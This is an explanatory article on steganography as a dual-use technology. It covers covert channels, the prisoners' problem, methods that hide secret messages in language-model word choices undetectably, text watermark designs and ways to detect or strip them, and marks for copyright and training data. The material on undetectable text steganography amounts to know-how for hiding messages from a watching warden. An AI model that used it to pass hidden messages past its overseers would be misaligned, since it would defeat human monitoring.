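# Steganography as a Dual-Use Technology: Watermarks, Censorship Circumvention and Malicious Covert Channels

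## Steganography, watermarks and covert channels defined

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material so that nobody suspects a message is there. The material can be a photograph, a song, a computer program or a paragraph of text. The practice dates back to ancient times, and Herodotus tells of a warning to the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. It is a policy problem today because very different people use the same family of techniques. Publishers hide marks in films and books to prove ownership, and AI companies hide them in machine-made images and text to show where the material came from. Dissidents can hide messages from state censors. Criminals can send hidden instructions to malware, or carry stolen data out of a company's network without setting off an alarm.

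The spacing between words can carry hidden information for very different purposes. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) repeats a story about Margaret Thatcher, who was irritated by leaks of cabinet documents in the 1980s and apparently had word processors programmed to encode their identity in the gaps between words, so that a leaked page would point to the disloyal minister. By 1998, electronic publishers were testing similar techniques for copyright notices and serial numbers. A spy could use the same gaps to send a report. If the writer encrypts the hidden information first, nobody without the key can tell from the gaps which purpose they serve.

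### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually introduce the subject with a story that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories put forward in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells, by convention called Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letter, and the warden reads every letter. If they used encryption, the warden could not read the message but would see that it held a secret, and would put them both in solitary confinement. So Alice has to write a letter that looks innocent, about the food or the weather, in which Bob can still find the plan.

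In the field's vocabulary, the innocent-looking material in this story is the *cover*, and the information Alice hides in it is the *payload*, measured in bits. A cover with a payload inside is a *stego object*, or a *stegotext* if it is text. Alice and Bob also share a secret *key* that determines where and how Alice hides the payload. Anderson and Petitcolas assume, as cryptographers do, that the warden knows the general method, so the prisoners' safety depends only on the key.

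A key can conceal where a payload is hidden in a digital photograph. The file stores each pixel's colour as a number, and changing the last binary digit of that number is usually invisible. A crude program writes the payload into those digits in order, so an alert warden can easily find it and wipe it out. A better program uses the key to generate a long random-looking sequence that selects which pixels carry the payload, so a warden without the key does not know which pixels to examine.

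A *passive warden* only inspects what passes. Detecting hidden messages is called *steganalysis*. An *active warden* also alters what passes to try to destroy any payload. Almost any filter will do this to the photograph, because it changes many of the last digits. Twentieth-century postal censors acted as active wardens when they deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the choice of word was the real message.

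In Simmons's own version of the story, the warden could read every letter, but the prisoners feared forgeries, so each letter carried extra digits that proved who had sent it. Simmons showed that those digits could also carry a secret without changing the visible text. He later described the tradeoff in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a message has *r* bits of authentication, the sender can use *l* of them as a covert channel, leaving *r* − *l* bits for authentication. With 20 authentication bits, a blind forgery succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners divert 10 of them, each letter carries 10 secret bits and a forgery succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

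The story of the prisoners grew out of a classified problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, and conceal others, such as their location. Each side therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle forbidden data past its monitors. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons told the story to get academics to work on this problem, so the modern study of hidden messages began with concern about how to stop them.

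### Neighbouring techniques

*Encryption* conceals what a message means but not that it exists, and this is often not enough. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that worried about criminals listening to its radios. It found that scrambling the traffic did not solve the problem, because the criminals reacted to the presence of encrypted signals nearby. Steganography addresses this weakness by hiding the message's existence, and a careful sender encrypts the payload before hiding it.

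A *watermark* is a hidden signal in a work that carries information about the work itself, such as its owner or its machine origin. Watermarking and steganography use many of the same methods, but a watermark has to survive attempts to defeat it, and its presence need not be secret. Alice and Bob fail as soon as the warden notices that a letter contains a payload, whereas a film studio can announce that every copy is marked without defeating the mark's purpose. A pirate defeats the mark by removing it or by adding so many others that a court cannot tell which one is genuine. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide for companies that must mark AI output under the EU's AI Act, defines a watermark as both imperceptible to people and recoverable after someone has altered the content. An example would be a faint pattern in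 the pixels of a generated image that a detector can still find after compression.

*Signed metadata* is a note attached to a file that records where the file came from, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering. It is stored alongside the content, not hidden in it. An image generator might attach a note with the company's name and the time of creation. The Code does not name a product for this, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA, an open standard for recording the origin of media files, the only technology that fits the Code's terms. A screenshot copies the picture without the note, and plain text in a chat window has nowhere to put one. The Code therefore generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio and video, but for plain text a watermark alone is enough. Under the timetable the European Commission gave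 in June 2026, the legal duty to mark AI output began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December.

*Fingerprinting*, in the Code's sense, identifies a work without adding anything to it. A company reduces each work to a short descriptor, stores the descriptors in a database, and later checks whether an unknown work matches one of them. A video platform can recognise a known song this way even if the uploader has compressed it. For text, a company can simply log everything its system wrote. The word also has an older meaning, which still causes confusion. Anderson and Petitcolas use it for a seller's practice of hiding a different serial number in each customer's copy, so that a pirated copy identifies the customer who leaked it. That serial number would now be called a watermark, as would Thatcher's word spacing.

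The broadest category is the *covert channel*, any path that carries information although nobody meant or permitted it to. In an early description of the problem, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks all files and messages, the program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and a second program can observe the slowdowns and read them as ones and zeros. Such a channel may be very slow, but Lampson argued that a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the program has some effect on the machine, however small.

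That case involves no cover text. Lampson also considered a program that encodes the customer's data in the bill for its services, a copy of which goes to the program's owner. This is much closer to steganography, with the bill as the cover, but Lampson classified it separately, as misuse of a legitimate channel. Later usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *covert channel* as any "unintended or unauthorized" channel within a system that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Under that definition, an employee who hides company secrets in holiday photographs for a colleague without clearance is using steganography to create a covert channel.

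### How a language model writes, and how much room it leaves

Much of the current work on hidden messages concerns text from language models, because a language model writes by making random choices. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. It then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are called the *next-token distribution*. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

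Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow the weather will be", and a language model chooses the next word at random, with probability 1/2 for "mild", 1/4 for "cold" and 1/4 for "wet". Two runs of the model may produce different forecasts, both of them normal output, and the reader cannot see how the software chose the word. A sender can therefore hide information in the text by using a secret message to determine the choice, while every word remains one the model might have written anyway. Text watermarks can also work by influencing this choice.

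*Entropy* measures how wide the opening is. It is the average number of bits of free choice in a distribution, and the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the possible next words. A word with probability 1/2 contributes 1/2 × 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/4 contributes 1/4 × 2 bits. For the weather forecast this gives

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

A sender who wants to leave the odds unchanged can hide at most 1.5 bits at this step on average. A hundred such steps would hold 150 bits, or about eighteen characters of ordinary computer text. Many steps hold far less. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word, so the entropy is close to zero and the step can hide almost nothing. Short texts are also hard to watermark. The experts who drafted the EU Code exempt texts of fewer than 200 tokens because, they say, many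 of them cannot carry a watermark with even basic reliability.

Before language models, people mostly hid messages in text by editing something already written. They swapped synonyms, rearranged sentences or adjusted the spacing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu et al., 2026), which reviews 148 methods, notes that such edits can hide little data because only some words have a usable substitute. A sender who generates the whole text from a prompt can hide data in the choice of every word.

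Generating the stegotext also changes what a sender can prove about its security. Formal definitions call a scheme *perfectly secure* if its stegotexts have exactly the same distribution as innocent texts, so that the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is zero. In 1998, Anderson and Petitcolas saw that the main obstacle to such proofs was the need for an accurate model of the cover, which nobody had for photographs or English text. A sender who writes with a language model has the exact probabilities. But the innocent texts in the comparison are then also generated by the model, so the proof helps only where machine-written text is not suspicious in itself.

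### Two senses of "dual use"

Yan and colleagues call the hiding of messages in text "dual-use in nature" because it can protect personal privacy and also enable malicious communication. They are using the term in its broad sense, for a technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. In export-control law, it has a narrower sense and refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Spread-spectrum signalling, which scatters a faint signal so widely that an enemy has trouble finding or jamming it, fits the narrow sense. Armies use it for battlefield radio, and designers of copyright marks have borrowed it for pictures and sound, though neither use need be harmful. A technique that helps both dissidents and data thieves is dual-use in the broad sense, even if it has no military use. Most of the dispute about hidden messages concerns the broad sense.

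The broad sense is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which uses count as harmful. Yan and colleagues open their survey by noting that repressive governments can spot and block encrypted traffic, which is a reason to want steganography. Their ethics statement then lists evading "legal censorship" as a misuse. Both descriptions can fit the same message, because censorship is usually legal in the country that practises it.

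There are three competing views of hidden messages. Rights holders and regulators who want AI output to be recognisable see hidden marks as a public good and want them to survive copying and editing. Opponents of censorship want better concealment because they believe that, where the state punishes private communication, people are safe only if nobody can see that they are communicating. Security specialists see a channel that gets past all their inspections, and want to detect it or shut it down. These groups disagree partly over values, but also over technical questions that evidence can at least narrow. One is whether a warden can detect hidden messages at all, now that machines write so much ordinary text. A detector that catches data thieves would also be useful to a censor. Another is whether an active warden can destroy covert messages without also destroying lawful watermarks, which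 may depend on the same word choices. If neither detection nor removal can separate good uses from bad, it is unclear what other safeguard could.

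## How the same word-choice step carries a watermark or a secret message

Suppose a language model has written "The weather today was cold and", and it gives the next word a probability of 1/2 for "overcast", 1/4 for "grey" and 1/4 for "dull". Normally, a random number picks the word. To hide a message or a watermark, someone replaces that random number without changing the model.

A sender with a secret message first encrypts it. Good encryption produces bits that look like fair coin tosses, and the sender uses them to choose the words. If the next bit is 0, the next word is "overcast". If the next two bits are 10, it is "grey", and if they are 11, it is "dull". The bits start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time and with 11 a quarter of the time, so the three words turn up exactly as often as the model would have used them. The word carries one bit half the time and two bits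 the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits a word, which is the full entropy of this distribution.

The receiver needs the encryption key and the same model and prompt as the sender. Running the model on the text so far gives the receiver the same three probabilities, and therefore the same table of codes. The receiver reads "grey", writes down 10, moves on to the next word, and decrypts the whole string at the end.

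A code of this kind, which gives shorter strings to more likely words, is called a Huffman code. It reproduces the model's probabilities exactly only if each one is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Slides by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) give a distribution for a similar sentence that doesn't fit this pattern: "grey" 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05. A Huffman code would produce "cloudy" one time in eight instead of one in twenty, and a warden with enough text might notice. Newer methods avoid this. Of the six provably secure ones that Yan and colleagues compare, four leave the distribution unchanged at every step.

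For a watermark, the company that runs the model computes the number from a secret key and the last few words. Suppose the key and the words "today was cold and" yield a number between 0 and 1 that nobody without the key could predict. The software writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.5, "grey" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "dull" if it is higher. The words again keep their usual frequencies. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether each word matches. Every word matches in the model's own text, while in unmarked text with the same odds a word matches by luck 3/8 of the time (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4), so twenty matches in a row would happen by luck about three times in a billion.

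The sender of a secret message chooses the bits, and the receiver learns something new from every word. The watermark's number depends only on the key and the text, both of which the key holder already has, so all the matches together show only that the model probably wrote the text.

To check this simple watermark, the key holder needs the model's probabilities at every word, and therefore the prompt, which is rarely available for a text found on the web. The text watermarks in use today require only the key and the text to check.

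### The main text watermarks

The best-known design uses lists of favoured words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes software that feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities as usual, and draws the next token. That token then determines the lists for the following step.

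Adding δ to a word's score multiplies its weight by *e* to the power δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "grey" is green in the weather example and the other two words are red, its probability rises from 25% to 71%. The effect is small when one word is almost certain. A word with a probability of 99% stays at 93% or higher, even if it is red and all the alternatives are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a cruder version that bans red words, but it can forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

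To test a text, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists will hit a green token about γ of the time. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance surplus. A text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and 130 green tokens has a surplus of 30, and the typical chance surplus is 7.07, so z = 4.24. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, at which about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 are wrongly flagged, so a university that checked a million honest essays would falsely accuse about 30 students.

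In their experiment, the small open model OPT-1.3B continued about 500 news texts by 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and the test detected the watermark in 98.4% of the texts. The misses were mainly low-entropy texts, typically passages the model was reciting from memory. Repetition causes false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written profile that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from the name, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

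In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed keeping the model's word probabilities and changing only how the software picks a word. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the largest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, "grey" has 0.25 and 0.8, and "dull" has 0.25 and 0.3. The software picks "grey", because 0.8⁴ = 0.41 is larger than 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.3⁴ = 0.01. The exponent lowers the values of unlikely words just enough that each word is chosen with its own probability *p*, as long as the *r* values behave like random numbers.

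The detector recomputes *r* for each word in the text. These numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because a high number made a word more likely to be chosen. For the weather example, they would average 0.73. After "The capital of France is", the average would be close to 0.5, since "Paris" is chosen whatever its number is.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, presented in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024), chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The research group blog Blopig describes the procedure in *Claude now watermarks its text*. For a tournament of *m* rounds, the software draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed. The key and the preceding words determine *m* random-looking bits for each word, one per round. In each match, the word with the higher bit for that round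 advances, and a coin toss settles a tie.

With two rounds there are four candidates. For example, the draw might produce "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "dull", with first- and second-round bits of 0 and 1 for "overcast", 1 and 0 for "grey", and 0 and 0 for "dull". In the first round, "grey" beats one "overcast", while the other "overcast" ties with "dull" and wins the random tie-break. In the second round, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word. The detector looks up the bits for all the words in the text. Ones make up about half of these bits in unmarked text and more than half in marked text.

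The AI company Anthropic now uses a version of this tournament in its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to Aaronson's proposal, because they all change only the source of the randomness.

### When the model's odds stay the same

Favoured lists alter the model's odds, and an outsider can sometimes notice. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test in which the tester repeatedly asks a model to choose a word from a short list and varies the words just before the choice. An unmarked model may well prefer some answers, but that preference depends little on the preceding words, whereas with favoured lists it shifts whenever they change. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, points out that this works only if the model is truly uncertain about the answer and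 the tester varies all the words that go into the hash. A model may also have a natural preference that depends on the preceding words, which would cause a false positive. *BiMark* (2025) reduces the distortion by using coin flips to determine which words to favour, so that the shifts cancel out on average.

For a single word, Aaronson's rule preserves the odds exactly when averaged over all possible keys. So does the tournament with two candidates in each match, since each bit is as likely to help one as the other. But a company does not change its key at every word, and with a fixed key the same preceding words always give the same numbers. If a user asks a model to complete the weather sentence a hundred times, Aaronson's rule produces the same word every time, whereas an unmarked model's choice would vary. The tournament's choice still varies somewhat because its candidates are drawn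 at random, but it favours the same words each time. SynthID-Text can therefore switch the watermark off when it has already used the same preceding words. It also has a setting that distorts the odds to strengthen the signal.

Hashing more of the preceding words makes repeats rarer but the mark more fragile, because changing one word changes the numbers for every later word whose hash includes it. Christ and Gunn worked out this tradeoff in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) for a simplified model in which each token is a single bit. If the hash covers ℓ tokens, patterns become visible after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) texts, and the mark survives only if the share of altered tokens is well below 1/ℓ. For ℓ = 20, that means about a thousand texts and an error rate well under 5%.

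Another approach is to store one long random sequence as the key and start from its beginning in every response. Any single response then has exactly the model's original distribution. Across many responses, however, the first word is always biased toward the same choices, and so is the second. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) addresses this lack of variety with schemes based on machines that move randomly between states.

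Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and, as Anthropic reports, found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark does not make the text worse for readers. However, a statistician with thousands of responses might still detect it, and a secret message has to avoid that kind of detection.

### Undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes

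Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after asking as many questions as they like and basing each on earlier answers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, notes that no watermark can meet this standard against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could in effect try every key. The standard also guarantees quality, because any decline in the text that a practical program could measure would reveal the watermark.

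Their construction avoids repeated numbers. The software begins each response with ordinary random choices and continues until they contain enough entropy that the same opening is very unlikely to occur again. It then combines this opening with the key to generate the numbers for the rest of the response. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on that assumption. However, the detector works only if long stretches of text survive word for word. A user can defeat it by asking the model to scatter emojis at random through its answer and then deleting them.

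Christ and Gunn overcame this with what they call a *pseudorandom code*. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy, but anyone who sees enough coded messages can detect that structure. In a pseudorandom code, only the key holder can detect it. To everyone else, the coded message, or *codeword*, looks like a series of coin tosses.

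The hidden structure is a set of parity checks. Each check picks out a few positions in the codeword whose bits add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks. A codeword passes noticeably more, even after considerable damage, so the key holder can detect it by counting the checks that pass. If each check uses too few positions, an opponent can find the checks by trial and error, but if each uses too many, a little damage makes every check fail half the time. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

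To put a codeword into a text, the software lets each bit of the codeword influence one choice. Suppose again that tokens are single bits, and that the model gives 1 a probability of 0.3. If the codeword's bit is 0, the software writes 0. If it is 1, the software writes 1 with probability 0.6. Half the codeword's bits are ones, so 1 appears in the text 30% of the time, matching the model's probability. The text therefore differs from the codeword in some places, and the code corrects these errors along with any later edits. Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, if the text is long enough and has enough entropy. For random deletions, they also have to assume that the text does not repeat words too often.

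All of this assumes that certain problems about noisy codes are hard to solve. In an earlier version of the paper, one such assumption was false for the sizes Christ and Gunn had chosen. A reviewer pointed this out, and they changed the sizes without losing any result.

A watermark needs only one codeword message, which stands for "marked". Christ and Gunn point out that the same procedure becomes steganography if the sender encodes a longer message. A crude method uses a codeword for each 1 and a random string for each 0, but it takes a whole block of text to send each bit. Their efficient version uses the crude method once, to send a short random seed. The sender then uses the seed to scramble an ordinary error-correcting encoding of the message, and the receiver uses it to unscramble the message. The payload grows in proportion to the length of the text and survives random substitutions.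 Christ and Gunn add in a footnote that the scheme is also an undetectable "multi-bit" watermark, because the receiver does not need the prompt.

Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, reached the same result by a different method, extending the 2023 watermark so that it could carry any secret payload. The journal version is titled *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*.

Any undetectable watermark can carry a secret message, though slowly, because a sender can watermark a text to send a 1 or leave it unmarked to send a 0. If watermarked text and text with a secret message are each indistinguishable from ordinary model output to anyone without the keys, they are also indistinguishable from each other to that person. A company can check for its own watermark with its key, but the result does not rule out a secret message in some of the word choices.

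The proofs do not apply to favoured lists, whose effects outsiders can sometimes measure. They also assume that the sender controls how the software draws its words. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, but an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does not.

### Where the line falls

Since the mechanism can be identical, the difference has to lie in how people use it.

| | Secret message | Watermark |
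|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Private communication | Evidence about a work's owner, origin or recipient |
| Payload | Any message that fits | Often just "marked", sometimes an identifier |
| Adversary | A warden looking for hidden messages | Someone who wants to remove or forge the mark |
| Who knows a signal exists | Ideally only the sender and receiver | Often the public, though only a key holder may be able to check a particular text |
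| What it must survive | Inspection, and alteration if the warden is active | Copying, cropping and editing |

Payload is the least reliable of these tests. A watermark of 64 bits could hold a model's version number, a date and an account number. The same 64 bits could hold eight characters of a secret message, and if they are encrypted, nobody without the key can tell which they contain. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to put a digital signature inside the text, so that anyone can check the mark with a public key. The signature takes up hundreds of bits, more than many covert messages need, yet it plainly serves as a watermark. It might also carry a secret message at the same time, since Simmons discovered that the digits of a signature can hide one.

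A mark that identifies the buyer of a copy is harder to classify as either a watermark or steganography. A company could give each customer a separate key and test a leaked text against all of them, but it would need a stricter threshold. With a million customers and a threshold of z = 4, about thirty innocent people would match any given text. At z = 6, the chance of even one false match falls to about one in a thousand. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) develops schemes that trace text to a single user, or to a group of users who pool their outputs. The mark has the purpose of a watermark because it gives information about the copy, but the buyer carries it for the seller and may not know it is there. The seller can announce the marks openly, which may deter leaks. Thatcher's word spacing also identified the recipient, but it depended on secrecy, as steganography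 does, because a minister who knew about it could have retyped the page.

Claude's watermark is invisible to readers, but its existence is public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says which models have it and who can apply to use the detector. Access is so far open mainly to groups such as regulators, the police, news organisations and researchers, so a reader usually cannot find out whether a particular paragraph has the mark. The company also says that the mark contains nothing about the user. It is still a watermark because it serves its purpose even when people know it exists.

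The most useful test is still whether public knowledge of the signal would defeat its purpose. That depends on what whoever embedded the signal intended, so a warden who has only the text cannot determine the answer.

### When the receiver splits the text differently

Watermarks and secret messages also share a practical problem. A model produces a list of tokens, but people send each other text, so whoever checks the text has to split it into tokens again and may get a different list. For example, a model may write "nobody" as the two tokens "no" and "body", while the receiver's software reads it as the single token "nobody".

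In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) measured how often re-splitting a text changes its token list. They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with each of three models. For English text from Llama-2-7b, the list changed in 17.7% of 100-token texts and 53.0% of 400-token texts. For Chinese text from Qwen2.5-7b, it changed in 66.4% of 400-token texts. Only about 0.2% of the tokens in the Llama texts were affected, but a longer text has more places where an error can occur.

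Misread tokens harm a secret message much more than a watermark. If the receiver misreads one token, the model's next distribution and the table of codes are wrong, and the rest of the message may turn into nonsense. When Yan and Murawaki hid 128 bits in a text without any precaution, the receiver failed to recover them in about 10% of cases with Llama, 7% with Qwen and 5% with Swallow-7b, a Japanese model. A watermark detector adds up evidence from hundreds of words, so a wrong token affects only its own score and those of the few words whose hash includes it.

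Their remedy for steganography is to check every candidate word before assigning any codes. The sender's software attaches each candidate to the text so far, splits the result into tokens again, and discards the candidate if the token list changes. The receiver's software does the same, so both end up with the same table, and the receiver always recovers the message if nobody has altered the text. Discarding a candidate slightly changes the odds of the others. If the check eliminated "dull" from the weather example, "overcast" would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 and "grey" from 1/4 to 1/3. Such candidates are rare, and on average the method's KL divergence from the model's own distribution was 48% lower than that of the best earlier remedy.

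The proposed fix for watermarks takes less work. Many mismatches disappear as the text continues, so the software waits for a few more tokens, two for Llama and ten for the other models. If the mismatch remains, it goes back to the token that caused it and draws a different one. The gains are modest, as expected for such a rare error. With Llama, the average detection score rose from 7.58 to 7.73 for a version of Kirchenbauer's lists, and from 21.43 to 23.60 for a version of Aaronson's method, though the two scales are not comparable.

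A sender of secret messages who cannot accept even a small change in the token probabilities can instead use SyncPool, a 2025 method that groups ambiguous tokens together. According to Yan and colleagues, it recovers every message and leaves the distribution unchanged, but it takes more computation. It also hid less in Yan and Murawaki's experiments with Llama and Swallow, where it rarely reached three bits per token, while their own method hid well over three.

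## The case for hidden marks in copyrighted works and AI output

A photographer who sells a picture online can put a name in the corner and in the file's metadata. Anyone can crop out the corner, and taking a screenshot removes the metadata. A watermark in the pixels can survive both, so the photographer can still show where the picture came from. Publishers and film studios have made this argument for hidden marks since the 1990s, and regulators now apply it to the output of AI systems. They do not regard the hiding as deception, because its only purposes are to avoid spoiling the work and to make the mark hard to remove.

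### Proving ownership and tracing leaks

A detectable mark does not by itself prove ownership, because a pirate can confuse a court without removing it. Suppose a photographer keeps the original picture O, adds a faint pattern W, and publishes O + W. A pirate invents a pattern V, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents O + W − V as the original. Adding V to this fake gives exactly the published picture, so the pirate appears to have marked it. Even the photographer's original seems to contain V when an expert compares it with the fake. Scott Craver and colleagues described this attack in the late 1990s. They proposed computing the pattern from the original with a one-way function, so that a pirate cannot choose a pattern first and work backwards to a matching original.

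A studio can put a different mark in each copy of a film to help identify who leaked it. Studios send advance copies, called screeners, to people who vote on film awards. In January 2004, the marks in pirated screeners led investigators to Carmine Caridi, an actor with a vote in the Academy Awards, who had sent tapes to an acquaintance in Illinois. The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court awarded Warner Bros. $300,000 in damages. The marks showed only whose copies had leaked, and they would have been the same if a thief had taken the tapes from Caridi's letterbox. Investigators needed other evidence to learn how the films got from Caridi to the internet.

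Recipients can also work together. If two of them compare their copies, every difference exposes part of the mark, and they can mix the two versions to produce a copy that matches neither. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that still identifies at least one culprit if up to *c* recipients collude. It needs about

100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

marked positions, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For five colluders and a chance of one in a billion, that comes to roughly 52,000 positions. A feature film has room for that many, but a short memo does not, so individual marks work much better for films than for leaked documents.

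### The SDMI challenge

The music industry hoped to use watermarks to control copying directly. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 music and technology companies, planned for music players to check for a watermark and block unauthorised recordings. In September 2000 it invited the public to break its candidate technologies, including four watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had to remove the mark from the second song without ruining the sound, and an online checker reported whether they had succeeded.

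Edward Felten of Princeton University and colleagues compared the two versions of the first song to see what the marking had changed. In one case they found faint echoes whose delay varied over time, and then found a patent describing a similar scheme. The checker accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. They gave up any claim to the prize money because accepting it required confidentiality, and prepared a paper for a conference in April 2001.

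Shortly before the conference, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America and SDMI warned Felten's team that they could face legal action if they published the paper. They withdrew it. The association then said it had never intended to sue, but Felten and several colleagues went to court in June to establish their right to publish. They presented the work at another conference that August. In November a judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, so no court decided whether the threat had any legal basis.

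The challenge helped the attackers by giving them a song with and without the mark. But SDMI's plan had a weakness even without the challenge, because putting a detector in every music player gives every pirate a device that reveals whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked. A studio that traces leaks can keep its only detector private. The makers of AI watermarks must now also choose between distributing their detectors and keeping them private.

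### US law on removing marks

The threat against Felten's team relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which added sections 1201 and 1202 to title 17 of the US Code. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a work, and bans the supply of tools for bypassing locks on access or copying. SDMI's watermarks were meant to work as part of such a lock, because players would act on them. A mark that merely names the owner doesn't control access or copying, so section 1201 probably doesn't protect it.

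Section 1202 is a better fit. It forbids anyone to intentionally remove "copyright management information", such as the title, the author and the terms of use, without permission. Removal breaks this rule only if the person knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that it will enable or conceal an infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

The definition leaves out personally identifying information about the user of a copy. An owner's name in a film is therefore clearly protected, but a serial number that identifies the buyer may not be, even though a pirate has more reason to remove it. Section 1202 also fits AI output poorly. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author, so removing the watermark from purely machine-written text often conceals no infringement.

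### Marks that reveal training data

Authors can also use hidden marks to test whether an AI company trained a model on their work, as Johnny Wei, Ryan Wang and Robin Jia describe in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024). Before publication, the author generates a long random string of characters and inserts it into many documents. Once the model is available, the author measures its *loss* on the string, which is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. A low loss means that the model predicted the string well.

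The author then draws, say, 999 new strings in the same way and measures the model's loss on each. If the model was not trained on the marked string, that string has one chance in 1,000 of having the lowest loss. This avoids a common problem with simpler tests, which is that a model may predict a novel well because the novel is full of clichés. Nothing comparable makes one random string easier to predict than another.

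A string of gibberish is easy for a reader or a filter to spot. Wei and colleagues also tested a less visible mark, which replaces some letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes. To test the idea on a very large model, they used random-looking hashes already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper could easily plant a string in 90 articles, but a novelist with three books would find it harder. Another obstacle is that many AI companies delete duplicate passages before training.

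Follow-up studies have had mixed results. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their tests could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times. They could detect long sequences repeated 1,000 times, but the best test ranked a planted sequence above an unplanted one only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same group later varied the copies slightly to get them past filters for duplicates. Replacing four tokens in each copy reduced the equivalent score only from 90% to 87%. These scores are not comparable with the 75% because the group planted the sequences in a short final stage of training, when a model memorizes more.

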